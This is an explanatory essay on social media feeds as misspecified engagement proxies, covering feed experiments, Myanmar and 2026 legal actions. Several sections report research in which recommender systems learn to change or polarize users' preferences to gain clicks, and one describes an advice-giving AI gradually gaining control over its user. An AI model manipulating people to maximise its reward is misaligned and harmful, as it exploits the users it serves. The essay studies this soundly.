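The model that predicts likes and replies learns from a correct signal, because users did like or reply to the posts in its training data. The error is in the ranking weights, which treat a reply as valuable whatever its content. Feeds therefore fail the first of the three questions for sorting failures, which makes this a case of misspecification. The check that Langosco and colleagues suggested gives the same result, because a feed that spreads arguments still scores highly on the engagement it was built to produce. The health care risk score failed in a similar way, because it accurately predicted costs but hospitals needed to know about illness.

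Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, trace the problem beyond any one company's incentives to the assumption that what users do shows what they want. Yet many people seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms. Narayanan adds that platforms favor signals that require almost no effort from users, such as watch time, because they get far more of them than of deliberate ratings. These signals mostly record quick, emotional reactions. A user may swipe past a doctor's reminder to get a flu shot and linger on an angry video that they later regret watching.

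Changing the proxy can remove one distortion and leave others. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading or sexualized thumbnails became common. It then switched to ranking by expected viewing time. Under that measure, a video scores low if viewers leave after a few seconds, but it still scores high if they watch for an hour and regret it.

The case for calling this misgeneralization is that engagement may once have been a better guide to satisfaction. When a feed consisted mostly of news from friends, a reply was probably part of a conversation that both people enjoyed. Once replies determined how many people saw a post, publishers started writing posts to provoke them. The proxy had worked on the old posts but stopped working on the new ones, which seems similar to the CoinRun agent running past the coin.

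A feed does resemble the CoinRun agent, but the agent's training signal was correct. A feed's training signal rewards engagement, and the feed produces engagement both before and after its inputs change. The failure to generalize was in the designers' belief that engagement shows what people value, which probably wasn't fully true to begin with. In *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You*, Myers describes Stanford research on measuring the gap between what people value and what feeds amplify. If that gap exists even for ordinary posts from friends, no change of inputs is needed to explain it.

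A misgeneralized feed would show up as a problem in the company's engagement figures, while a misspecified feed looks fine in them. Suppose a model learned in one country that people watch short videos to the end, and the company then used it in a country where people prefer long ones. Engagement would be disappointing, and the company would notice and retrain the model.

So feeds are a good test of what happens when a wrong proxy reaches billions of people, but they are not evidence that training often produces misgeneralized heuristics.

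### How strongly feeds optimize

Feeds are also an imperfect example of weak optimization. Even a single ranking decision is a search in a narrow sense, because the software scores about 500 candidates and puts the highest-scoring one first. If the scores were normally distributed, the top post would be about three standard deviations above the average candidate. That is stronger selection than picking the best of 100, as in the earlier Goodhart example. But the search goes only one step deep. It compares posts for the next screen, and doesn't compare sequences of posts or predict how the feed will affect the reader later.

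Most of the optimization takes place in training and in the company. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. Across all users, there may be around a quadrillion records. The model learns from them which posts produce a reaction, without anyone having to understand why.

Platforms then use A/B tests to choose among versions of the whole system, and large platforms can detect tiny differences. Suppose 60% of users open an app on a given day, and the company tries a new ranking formula on 10 million people while keeping the old one for another 10 million. The difference between the groups will vary by chance with a standard deviation of only about 0.02 percentage points, so one day is enough to detect a real change of 0.1 points. If the company finds an improvement of 0.1% every week,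 engagement will be 30% higher after five years, although no single change looked aggressive.

This selection can also reject a better proxy. In early 2021, Facebook trained a model on user surveys to recognize posts that people considered "bad for the world", and used it to rank such posts lower. The first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version.

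With so much selection behind them, feeds can't show that a wrong proxy is dangerous without strong optimization.

### Russell's claim that feeds change their users

Some researchers think feeds have learned something closer to a strategy. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the best way for an algorithm to get clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". An algorithm can more easily find posts that a predictable user will click on, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks would learn to make people more extreme. Computing's *Social media* quotes Russell as saying that an algorithm learns to modify the user's mind "in order to maximise its own reward".

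Whether training can teach this depends mainly on its time horizon. Myopic training rewards a recommender only for the response to its current recommendation, while long-horizon training also rewards it for what the user does later. Suppose one post has a 30% chance of a click and leaves the user unchanged. Another has a 10% chance, but changes the user so that every later post has a 35% chance. A myopic recommender will choose the first. But starting with the second gives more clicks on average if the user sees more than five posts. Over 30 posts, it averages 10.25 clicks, compared with 9 from always showing the first kind.

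Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) showed in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that a simple long-horizon learner can discover this kind of strategy. Their program used Q-learning, as did the pricing programs that learned to keep prices high. It recommended 30 articles in a row to simulated users, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The users became more attached to their own side whenever they saw articles from the opposing side.

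With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It then used their stronger preference for left-wing articles to get more clicks. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on right-wing ones. Showing seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones would lose about two clicks. If this raised the chance for left-wing articles to the simulation's maximum of 75%, the last 15 articles would get about five extra clicks. The program exploited every type of user except the centrist.

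Like the pricing programs, it did this without planning at run time. But Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into the simulation. They based it on studies that found seeing opposing views can make people more partisan, and they describe their version as greatly simplified.

### Whether myopic training prevents it

Making a recommender myopic can fail as a safeguard. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a simple game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner that gets credit only for the current round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training almost none did.

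The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups, the learners often began to cooperate. Each learner's own training was still myopic, but learners that had cooperated earlier had more points at the time of selection. In a toy news recommender, the same procedure made predictions more accurate and changed the simulated users' interests faster and further.

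A/B testing resembles this procedure. If a company compares ranking formulas over several weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement, it may favor a formula that changes people in the meantime, even if each prediction concerns only the next click. But selection in the simulation was far more frequent than live tests would allow, and it copied the learners' internal settings directly. The result shows that myopic training can fail as a safeguard, but not how often it fails.

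A myopic recommender can also change people without any incentive to do so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated both kinds of training. The long-horizon recommender drove users' preferences toward a single point, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. To measure the effect, they compared each user's preferences $u_t$ with the preferences $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ that the same user would have had without the recommender, approximated by random recommendations. If $x_t$ is the item the user chose at time $t$, the distance is

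$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

For example, if a video is worth 0.8 to someone now but would have been worth 0.3 without the feed, it adds 0.5 to the distance. Using a metric of this kind, Carroll and colleagues rated the long-horizon recommender 35% worse than the myopic one. A recommender trained with a penalty for such shifts did better than both and still produced engagement. The measure also penalizes good changes, such as a new interest in astronomy that the person is glad to have.

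### What is known about deployed feeds

A simpler explanation for extreme content is that people click on it, so a system that maximizes clicks shows it to them. This may make them more extreme, but the system gains nothing from that change and would behave the same way without it. A commenter proposed this explanation in reply to *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021), a forum post about Russell's claim. The post argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click on.

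Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering helps distinguish the explanations. A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. The commenter asked almost the same question about real feeds, and guessed that training would select the same model in both worlds because extreme content gets clicks immediately. The commenter's explanation seems more likely for an ordinary engagement-ranking feed. Russell's version requires the feed to give up clicks now for more clicks later, and the existence of extreme content doesn't show that any feed does this.

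Some companies have used training that could teach a system to influence people. Carroll and colleagues described optimization for long-term engagement as a growing trend in 2022, and mentioned work by YouTube and Meta that had significantly improved real-world performance. Another commenter on zdgroff's post said Facebook had experimented with long-horizon reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. But Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive existing and a system pursuing it. Influencing people may be too hard to learn, or other ways of getting engagement may work better. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) described the evidence for the first three as mixed.

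A longer horizon can also protect users. In a year-long test, Facebook found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it later. A company that looked only at the first weeks would have kept sending the extra notifications, even though they annoyed people. Long-horizon training would favor fewer notifications, and might favor polarizing someone, because both reduce clicks at first and increase them later.

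## What experiments on feeds have found

Angry posts are common in feeds, but the ranking may not be the cause, because people also choose which accounts to follow. Researchers use audits and field experiments to measure the ranking's effect. An audit compares the posts a platform selects for a person with those a simpler rule would have selected. A field experiment randomly assigns people to different feeds and later compares the groups. The usual comparison is with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows.

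### What the ranking selects and what users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter's ranking in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the ten tweets the ranking would have shown first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

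The ranked tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier. The political ones were also more partisan and more hostile to the other party, each by 0.24 standard deviations, which is enough to move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. After reading the ranked tweets, users felt somewhat worse about the other party and slightly better about their own.

Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking on. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what these users wanted in general, but there is fairly direct evidence that it was a misspecified proxy for what they wanted from political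 content.

Asking people what they want has problems too. When the researchers re-sorted each user's tweets by the user's own answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because tweets from the other party and attacks on the user's own side disappeared. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking hostile tweets lower when answers tied largely fixed this, at least within the pool of about 20 tweets per user.

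The audit covered a single point in time, and its users were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It recorded how people felt right after reading a tweet, and those feelings may have worn off within the hour.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the ranked and chronological feeds again in the summer of 2023. Posts averaged about 13,200 likes in the ranked feed and 2,800 in the chronological one. News organizations' share of the posts people saw fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the ranked one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

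### Switching the ranking off and on

Outside academics ran the largest experiments with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

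NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that uncivil posts, about 3.2% of the usual Facebook feed, fell by 43% in the chronological feed. Content from untrustworthy sources, about 2.6% of the usual feed, rose by 69%. People also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other).

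Related experiments from the same project had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of 23,000 Facebook users for three months and found no change in political attitudes (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Another cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect either.

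The academics who led the project said they didn't know why such large changes in feeds had so little effect on attitudes. In UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), they suggested that the changes might have been too brief, that the platforms had been around for too long, or that people get information from many other places.

The comparison group is another problem. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook temporarily changed its ranking after the election as an emergency measure to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the experiment, the comparison group's feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual, which would make ranking look less harmful than it normally is.

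Meta's involvement also limited the researchers' independence. The project's outside evaluator, quoted by Iyer, said Meta had set the agenda but called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that a more recent study had 30 authors, 12 of them current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text.

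Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without help from X. They randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 of them at the end. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the study could test switching to the ranked feed as well as away from it.

Switching the ranking on moved these users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party loyalty and affective polarization did not change.

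Switching the ranking off did not reverse the shift. A reversal would have moved views by about −0.12, but the estimate was +0.02 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.03 to 0.06), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Gauthier and colleagues explain it by the accounts that people follow. The ranked feed shows posts from accounts a user doesn't follow yet, and X's ranking favored conservative posts and activists. Some users liked what they saw and followed the authors. By the end, 11.7% of the people who had switched the ranking on followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Posts by conservative accounts made up about 24% of what their chronological feeds would have contained, instead of 15%. (This estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval for the difference from 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points.)

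When such a user turns the ranking off, they still follow the same accounts and see those accounts' posts in chronological order. The feed's past output has become part of its later input, much as patrol records did in predictive policing. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, made a similar criticism of the Meta study in an interview reported in Stars and Stripes (2023). She argued that by the fall of 2020 many users had already joined huge groups whose posts would fill even a chronological feed.

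The account also complicates a common defense of ranking, because if ranking influences what people subscribe to, their subscriptions are partly a result of ranking. The defense is that audience demand may explain what people watch. In support of it, research on YouTube cited by Milli and colleagues found that people often reach extreme channels through their own subscriptions and links from elsewhere.

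There are two reasons for caution. First, people had chosen their original feed themselves, and those who had picked the chronological one were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. Second, followed accounts can explain only part of the Meta results. Switching the ranking on didn't change affective polarization on X, so there was no effect on polarization that could have persisted.

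It is also uncertain how much of the conservative tilt came from pursuing engagement. Gauthier and colleagues say such effects depend on the platform owner's preferences. But they cite an earlier study that found a tilt toward right-wing content when Twitter introduced its ranking in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought the company.

### Changing which posts rank high

A chronological feed changes many things at once. In the Meta experiment, it reduced incivility and increased untrustworthy content, and the effects of these two changes may have canceled out. Re-ranking experiments are more precise because they can move one kind of post while leaving the rest of the feed unchanged.

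In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's exposure to hostile political posts on X, as reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024). *Science* published the study in 2025. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four of the eight made up about 11% of the average feed. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The changes lasted a week, and 1,256 people completed the study.

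Participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving hostile posts down made them 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and adding hostile posts made them 2.5 degrees colder. A typical participant had 22 posts a day moved down or about five added, so even a few added posts a day may affect how people feel about the other party. Both estimates are rough. The first has a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the second's interval also barely excludes zero.

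People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling when the extension moved hostile posts down, but this effect did not appear in the survey after the experiment. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues compare their effects to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. This helps convey their size, but the final survey came a day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted. The study also included only people who saw a certain amount of politics in their feeds, and took place during an election campaign.

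*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects last for months. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities like curiosity and compassion, and another also moved down insults and outrage. The third added stories from 95 credible news sources. The last two replaced political posts, either with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans or with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value.

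Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler toward their own party. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

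An effect this small could be a fluke. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. However, the estimates for all five rankings pointed toward less polarization, which makes a fluke less likely. Many participants dropped out or skipped surveys, and only 3,739 answered the last one, although those who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

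These experiments also provide evidence about how strongly feeds optimize for engagement. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, once a system is fully optimized, any gain in something the proxy omits must reduce engagement. The results only partly fit this prediction. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement when they removed most hostile posts. In the longer experiment, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. So at least on X, some of the polarization was not necessary for maximum engagement.

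### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants and length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking off | Over 20,000 on each, three months | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Ranking off | About 3,800, seven weeks | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Ranking on | About 1,200, seven weeks | Policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, no change in polarization |
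| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down | 727, one week | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts added | 529, one week | 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | 9,386, up to six months | Polarization down 0.03 standard deviations |

The studies disagree partly because the researchers made different changes to the feeds. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, written by the organizers of the ranking challenge, gives this as the most likely reason that the challenge found an effect and the Meta project did not. A chronological feed has no rule against hostile posts, so it is an imprecise way to reduce hostility.

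The studies also measured different things. A person can come to care more about immigration without coming to dislike Democrats more, and the X users who switched the ranking on seem to have done something like that. The platforms differ too, since X is unusually political while most of what people see on Facebook isn't about politics.

Some of the results may not conflict. With 20,000 people in two equal groups, the standard error of a simple comparison is about 0.014 standard deviations, so an experiment can reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.04 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers lowers both figures, while weighting the sample to match the population raises them. The Meta experiments could therefore have missed an effect as small as the one in the ranking challenge.

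### What experiments on individuals miss

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people on a platform that otherwise stayed the same. To see what this leaves out, let $T_i$ be 1 if person $i$ has the new feed and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar T$ be the share of all users who have it. If the effects simply add up, the person's attitude is

$$y_i=y_0+a\,T_i+b\,\bar T$$

Here $a$ is the effect of one's own feed, and $b$ is the effect of everyone else's. In an experiment, $\bar T$ is practically zero for both groups, so the difference between them is $a$. If a platform gave everyone the new feed, attitudes would change by $a+b$, but experiments on individuals give no information about $b$.

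One part of $b$ is what other users post and share. As Iyer notes, people with chronological feeds in the Meta study still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. If ranking made those friends angrier, both groups would have been exposed to that anger, and comparing the groups would not reveal its effect. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that less polarized people share less polarizing material. That would make the effect of a platform-wide change larger than the one they measured.

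Another part is what professional authors write. About 208 million American adults who used Facebook in 2020 had a measurable political leaning, according to Iyer. The 23,000 users who saw no reshares were about one in 9,000 of them, so no publisher had a reason to write different headlines. When Facebook changed its ranking for everyone in 2018, publishers did respond to the new incentives. If a ranking rewarded constructive posts, publishers might write more of them, or they might learn to write attacks that its classifier doesn't recognize.

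Simulations can change everyone's feed at once, but they depend on assumptions about how people behave. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed by assuming that people follow whoever they retweeted in the previous month. Simulated engagement went up in about a third of the months, whereas people in the Meta experiment became less active.

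Most participants had also used these platforms for years before the experiments began, and a few months with a different feed may not undo what they had learned or the connections they had made. Having people leave a platform completely is a stronger test, though it removes much more than the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who left Facebook for a while in 2018 became less polarized. In a similar experiment before the 2020 election, people who deactivated their accounts reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

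An average can hide a large effect on a few people. The ranking challenge gave about 7,000 people an alternative feed. If the feed had made one in 1,000 of them dangerously radical, that would have been about seven people, too few to show up in a survey average.

### A small average effect and a billion people

A shift of 0.03 standard deviations moves an average person from the 50th percentile to the 51st, which nobody would notice. But the number of people with extreme attitudes can grow by more than this suggests. Suppose that hostility toward political opponents is normally distributed among a billion people, and that the most hostile 1%, or 10 million people, are potentially dangerous. If a feed makes everyone 0.03 standard deviations more hostile, that group grows to about 1.08%. By the same reasoning as in the expected-harm formula, a small change in each person adds roughly 800,000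 people to the group.

Critics of such calculations object that multiplying a tiny, uncertain effect by a large population proves little. They are right that the uncertainty grows along with the estimate. The ranking challenge's result appears to be significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, so its 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.05. In the example, that means anywhere from almost nobody to about 1.4 million additional people.

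The experiment also included only American desktop users willing to install an extension, and the billion people in the calculation may respond differently. The calculation assumes that the most hostile people shift as much as everyone else, which nobody has tested. They might shift much more, or their feelings might be too fixed for a feed to change.

It is also unclear how much harm polarization causes. Researchers disagree about whether people who dislike the other party more are also more willing to accept political violence, and the ranking challenge found no effect on support for violence. Effects reported in standard deviations on a survey scale don't show how many people were injured. Many other things, such as a news story or a rise in prices, probably have effects of a similar size, sometimes in the opposite direction.

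The objection is a sound reply to anyone who claims to have measured a great harm, but it applies equally to reassuring results. An experiment that finds no effect, give or take 0.03 standard deviations, is still compatible with those 800,000 people being affected. The experiments do rule out a large average effect from changing the feed, at least for American adults over a few months. They provide much less evidence about how many people it pushes over some dangerous threshold.

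### Myanmar

The most severe harm that critics attribute to a feed occurred in Myanmar, outside any experiment. In August 2017, after militants attacked police posts, the country's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate and called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

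The mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hatred, in a country where most users thought of it as the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, had told reporters earlier in 2018 that social media had played a "determining role". The mission did not estimate how much of the violence resulted from posts on Facebook, but it called for an independent investigation of that question. It also regretted that the company could not provide data on the spread of hate speech in the country.

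Facebook commissioned its own assessment from Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit consultancy, and published the results in November 2018. According to Facebook's summary, the consultancy concluded that the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. Facebook agreed with this conclusion.

Both investigations were about Facebook as a whole, and ranking was only one of several things that went wrong. Much of the hatred came from an organized campaign. The New York Times reported in 2018 that as many as 700 people in the military had worked on it, using fake accounts and popular pages about celebrities. People who followed those pages would have seen their posts in a chronological feed too. Moderation also failed. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing problematic posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. The persecution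 of the Rohingya had begun decades before Facebook existed, and there was deadly violence in 2012, when few people in Myanmar were online.

Facebook's ranking probably made things worse in Myanmar, because hateful posts attract the comments and shares that ranking rewards. Amnesty International argued in a 2022 report that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya. But no randomly chosen group in Myanmar had a chronological feed, and there was no similar country without Facebook for comparison. Facebook's much-criticized switch to "meaningful social interactions" can't have caused the massacres of 2017, because it came in January 2018.

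Ranking's share of responsibility for the killings may have no numerical value. If the killings required both an army willing to carry them out and widespread hatred that a feed helped to spread, removing either would have prevented them. In one sense, each would be responsible for all of the deaths, so the shares would add up to more than 100%.

Still, Myanmar is a reason not to generalize from the American experiments. A country with many news sources, working courts and two evenly matched parties can withstand a small influence from a feed. The same influence might be disastrous where nearly everyone gets their news from one feed and the people spreading hatred control an army.

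### Courts and regulators on feeds and minors

The experiments enrolled adults, so they can't resolve the claims about children and teenagers that reached courts and regulators in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), though a settlement is not a court finding that the claims were true.

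By late 2026, European regulators had reached only preliminary findings, which companies can contest. In February, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, and TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July, it objected to infinite scroll and autoplay on Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). These features keep people watching whatever the ranking selects. On November 6, the Commission issued a preliminary finding about TikTok's ranking itself (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The more a user interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends, which the Commission considers a danger, especially to minors and vulnerable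 adults.

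## Whether such harm would be corrected before it became catastrophic

When courts and regulators acted against feeds in 2026, YouTube had been ranking videos by expected viewing time for about 14 years. How much such a delay matters depends on how bad the harm can get in the meantime. Serious harm, meaning deaths, injuries or large losses, can occur while society as a whole keeps functioning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines two worse categories. A catastrophic risk is one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for instance through extinction.

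None of the harms from shallow proxies described so far was catastrophic by this definition. Even the killings in Myanmar, for which Facebook's share of the blame is unclear, fall short of the threshold of several million deaths.

### Why many people expect correction in time

People who accept that wrong proxies do damage can still expect the damage to stay limited. Their argument has four premises.

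1. A system that does not plan does not hide its errors or resist attempts to switch it off.
2. Its harms therefore become visible.
3. Companies, courts or governments then repair the system or withdraw it.
4. They do so before the harm becomes catastrophic.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o within days fits this pattern. But only the first premise is about the system's inability to plan. The other three are about people and institutions, and they could be false even if the system is very simple.

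Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, applies similar reasoning to addictive AI products, while warning that the whole subject is speculative. Plenty of people avoid heroin because they know what it does. Even if AI products became as addictive, Ngo expects similar knowledge about them to spread, along with tools such as website blockers, and concludes that AI-driven addiction may become a large public health problem but not a catastrophic threat. Ngo also expects normal precautions to deal with the risk that one bug in a centralized AI system could bring down an essential service such as the power grid, partly because people already distrust AI.

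Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that such harm would be corrected in time in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through high-stakes work over decades, as electricity did. In earlier research they had listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and they think safety is a major reason. They argue that a system has to prove itself in less critical jobs before anyone gives it important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

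They also argue that carelessness is bad for business. The self-driving company Cruise lost its license and fell behind Waymo, which had a better safety record. Regulators can step in where markets fail, as they did after the flash crash of 2010 with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically in an emergency.

This is a good argument against handing a power station to an untested planner. It is less reassuring about shallow proxies, because simple software can contain them too. Even the simplest formula for predicting medical costs would have had the same bias as the health care risk score. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Epic's sepsis model as an example of why adoption is slow, but hundreds of hospitals had installed it. We should also expect a misgeneralized heuristic to have a good record in less critical jobs, as long as those jobs resemble its training.

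### Harms that go unnoticed

A shallow heuristic's errors can be well hidden, even though it seems right that the heuristic won't scheme to hide them. Suppose a product has 100 faults, users complain about 90 of them, and the company fixes those. The remaining ten are the ones users don't complain about, even though nobody tried to hide them.

Other harms take a long time to appear. Chin gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and air conditioners. The appliances worked as intended, but in 1974 researchers proposed that CFCs might be destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out CFCs by signing the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989.

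So institutions did correct a diffuse, worldwide harm, but it took them 15 years from the first warning. Whether 15 years is too long depends on how fast the harm grows. Over that time, harm that stays the same every year adds up to 15 times the first year's damage, while harm that doubles every year adds up to almost 33,000 times.

To show that a learned heuristic can cause this kind of delayed harm, researchers would need a case where only long-term records revealed the problem. The health care risk score is the closest case so far, and strong evidence that a wrong proxy can be used for years without anyone noticing. The harm was serious but could hardly have become catastrophic, because the score only influenced who got extra care.

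A system's power can also grow after its release. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI that can only give advice. As its user comes to rely on it and stops second-guessing the answers, its advice comes to have the same effect as action. A check before launch might correctly find that no single answer can do much harm and still miss this growth in power. Suppose a user catches every error in the answers they check, but checks half of the answers at first and only one in 20 a year later. The share of errors that get through rises from 50% to 95%, although the model hasn't changed. This is one person's loss of control, and it would become catastrophic only if very many people, or a few very powerful ones, followed bad advice on something that mattered enormously.

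*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns of something similar in armed forces, where control might pass from people to machines so gradually that the shift goes undetected until people have already given up their authority. The paper suggests looking for this trend in data collected over many years, but says researchers still need a formal definition of what to measure. For now, there is little evidence either way.

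### Harms that people see and tolerate

Narayanan and Kapoor present social media as an exception to their argument. When a self-driving car hits someone, it is fairly easy to tell whether the car was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. It is much harder to show that a social media feed harmed someone. Research on feeds remains contested, regulators acted slowly, and competition from TikTok pushed other platforms to rely more on recommendations. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars in this respect and others to resemble social media.

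The best-documented weakness in the correction argument is probably that a dispute about causes can delay action for many years. This happened with feeds, even though critics, journalists and company employees had all raised the alarm. The case doesn't establish that the delay let a catastrophe happen, because the same dispute leaves the size of the harm unknown.

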